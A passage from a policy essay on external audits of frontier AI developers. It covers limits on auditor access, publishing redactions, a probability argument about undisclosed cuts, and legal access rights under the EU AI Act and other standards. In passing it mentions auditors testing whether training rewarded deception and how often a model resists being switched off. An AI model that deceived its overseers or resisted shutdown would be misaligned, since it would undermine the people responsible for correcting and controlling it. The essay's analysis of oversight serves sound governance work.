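The summer pilot used two of these safeguards, an escort and company devices. The rule that auditors may see only what they need is the hardest safeguard to reconcile with employee-like access. It works well for checking one specified claim, when everyone knows what the auditor needs, but badly when the auditor is looking for a problem that the developer has overlooked or hidden, because the developer can't say in advance which files matter.

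Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to relax the rule. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement and report their conclusions to the rest. An AI system could also analyse or summarise material that the company won't show to any outsider. The Hugging Face investigators' experience with AI agents is a reason for caution, because an auditor who can't see the original material can't check the AI's work for mistakes.

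Cryptographic tools may eventually help as well. A secure enclave, a protected computing environment, could let an auditor test a model or a dataset without seeing it. Charnock and colleagues say that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time and that such tools need to become more efficient for large computations.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a more limited view of outside assessment. It says developers may engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to give useful results, given the risk, the model's characteristics and the assessor's qualifications. It also distinguishes assessors who apply independent methods from those who examine how the developer did its own assessment. Matching depth to risk is sensible, and Charnock and colleagues do it too, but if the developer chooses the depth, one that underestimates a risk will also choose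 too shallow an audit of it.

### Publishing what an audit could not check

Readers can take an audit's limits into account only if the auditor can publish them. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency", and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

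Apollo can't publish something just because an employee said it. It must establish the fact independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. It controls the text of its report, subject to OpenAI's requests for redactions, and can say if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. But it can't publish any results about internal-only models, even though Apollo's case for embedding is partly that models can be dangerous before release. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report.

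A small calculation shows why undisclosed cuts matter. Suppose that a reader starts with even odds that a system has a serious problem. The audit finds such a problem with probability *s*, and the company removes it from the public report with probability *r*, leaving no sign of the cut. After a report that mentions no problem, the chance that there is one is

(1 − *s*(1 − *r*)) / (2 − *s*(1 − *r*)).

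Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a particular flaw, and an audit would find that flaw 60% of the time if it existed. If the published report doesn't mention the flaw and the company never removes findings, the chance that the model has it falls to 29%. If the company removes half of all findings, the chance is still 41%. When the auditor can say whether the company removed anything, readers of an uncut report can use the lower figure.

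A ban on redacting findings because they are unfavourable should keep *r* low, but won't reduce it to zero. Publishing a weakness in a company's monitoring would embarrass the company, but it could also help an attacker, so the company could have a legitimate reason to remove it. METR and Redwood faced this problem in the summer pilot without the right to disclose redactions. A report could avoid the problem by giving the number and severity of the removed findings without describing them.

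### Rights to query and rights to inspect

Auditors got nearly all the access described so far through contracts. OpenAI can decline Transluce's requests, and Anthropic could have chosen a different evaluator or none. The White House Accord doesn't change this, because it is voluntary. A law can create firmer rights, but a right to query a model gives its holder much less access than a right to inspect code, weights or records.

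Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission some right both to query models and to inspect them. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to judge compliance, if the information it has requested from the developer isn't enough, or to investigate EU-wide risks. The Commission can request access through an API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, activations or fine-tuning. The Commission could argue that they count as appropriate technical means, but a developer could dispute that.

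The Commission must give its reasons and a deadline when it requests access, and it can fine a developer that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Article 92 doesn't give METR, a university or a customer any access of their own.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers outside evaluators more directly. Signing is voluntary, but Charnock and colleagues explain that developers who sign must give external evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time. Under the code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, but the code doesn't specify what any of these involves. Charnock and colleagues believe the three terms correspond to their access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, the code would guarantee that evaluators can query the model but not always that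 they can inspect it, because a developer could sometimes comply by offering queries and very little information.

Their reading is a proposal and doesn't bind the Commission, and they expect the standards to change over time. If arrangements like Apollo's become common, a signatory will find it harder to argue that a week of queries is best practice.

Another standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation, so the access required depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator measuring a refusal rate might need only queries, while one checking whether training rewarded deception would need to see the training. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot. The standard has no legal force of its own, but regulators could adopt it or contracts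 could include it.

From 2028, Illinois will require developers to undergo audits. Unlike the Commission's power, this duty applies whether or not a regulator has asked to see the model. How much the auditor learns depends on what the developer has to hand over. If a law requires an audit but lets the contract set the terms of access, the developer and auditor could agree on queries alone. The auditor could then measure how often a model resists being switched off, but couldn't check whether the developer had trained it on the test.
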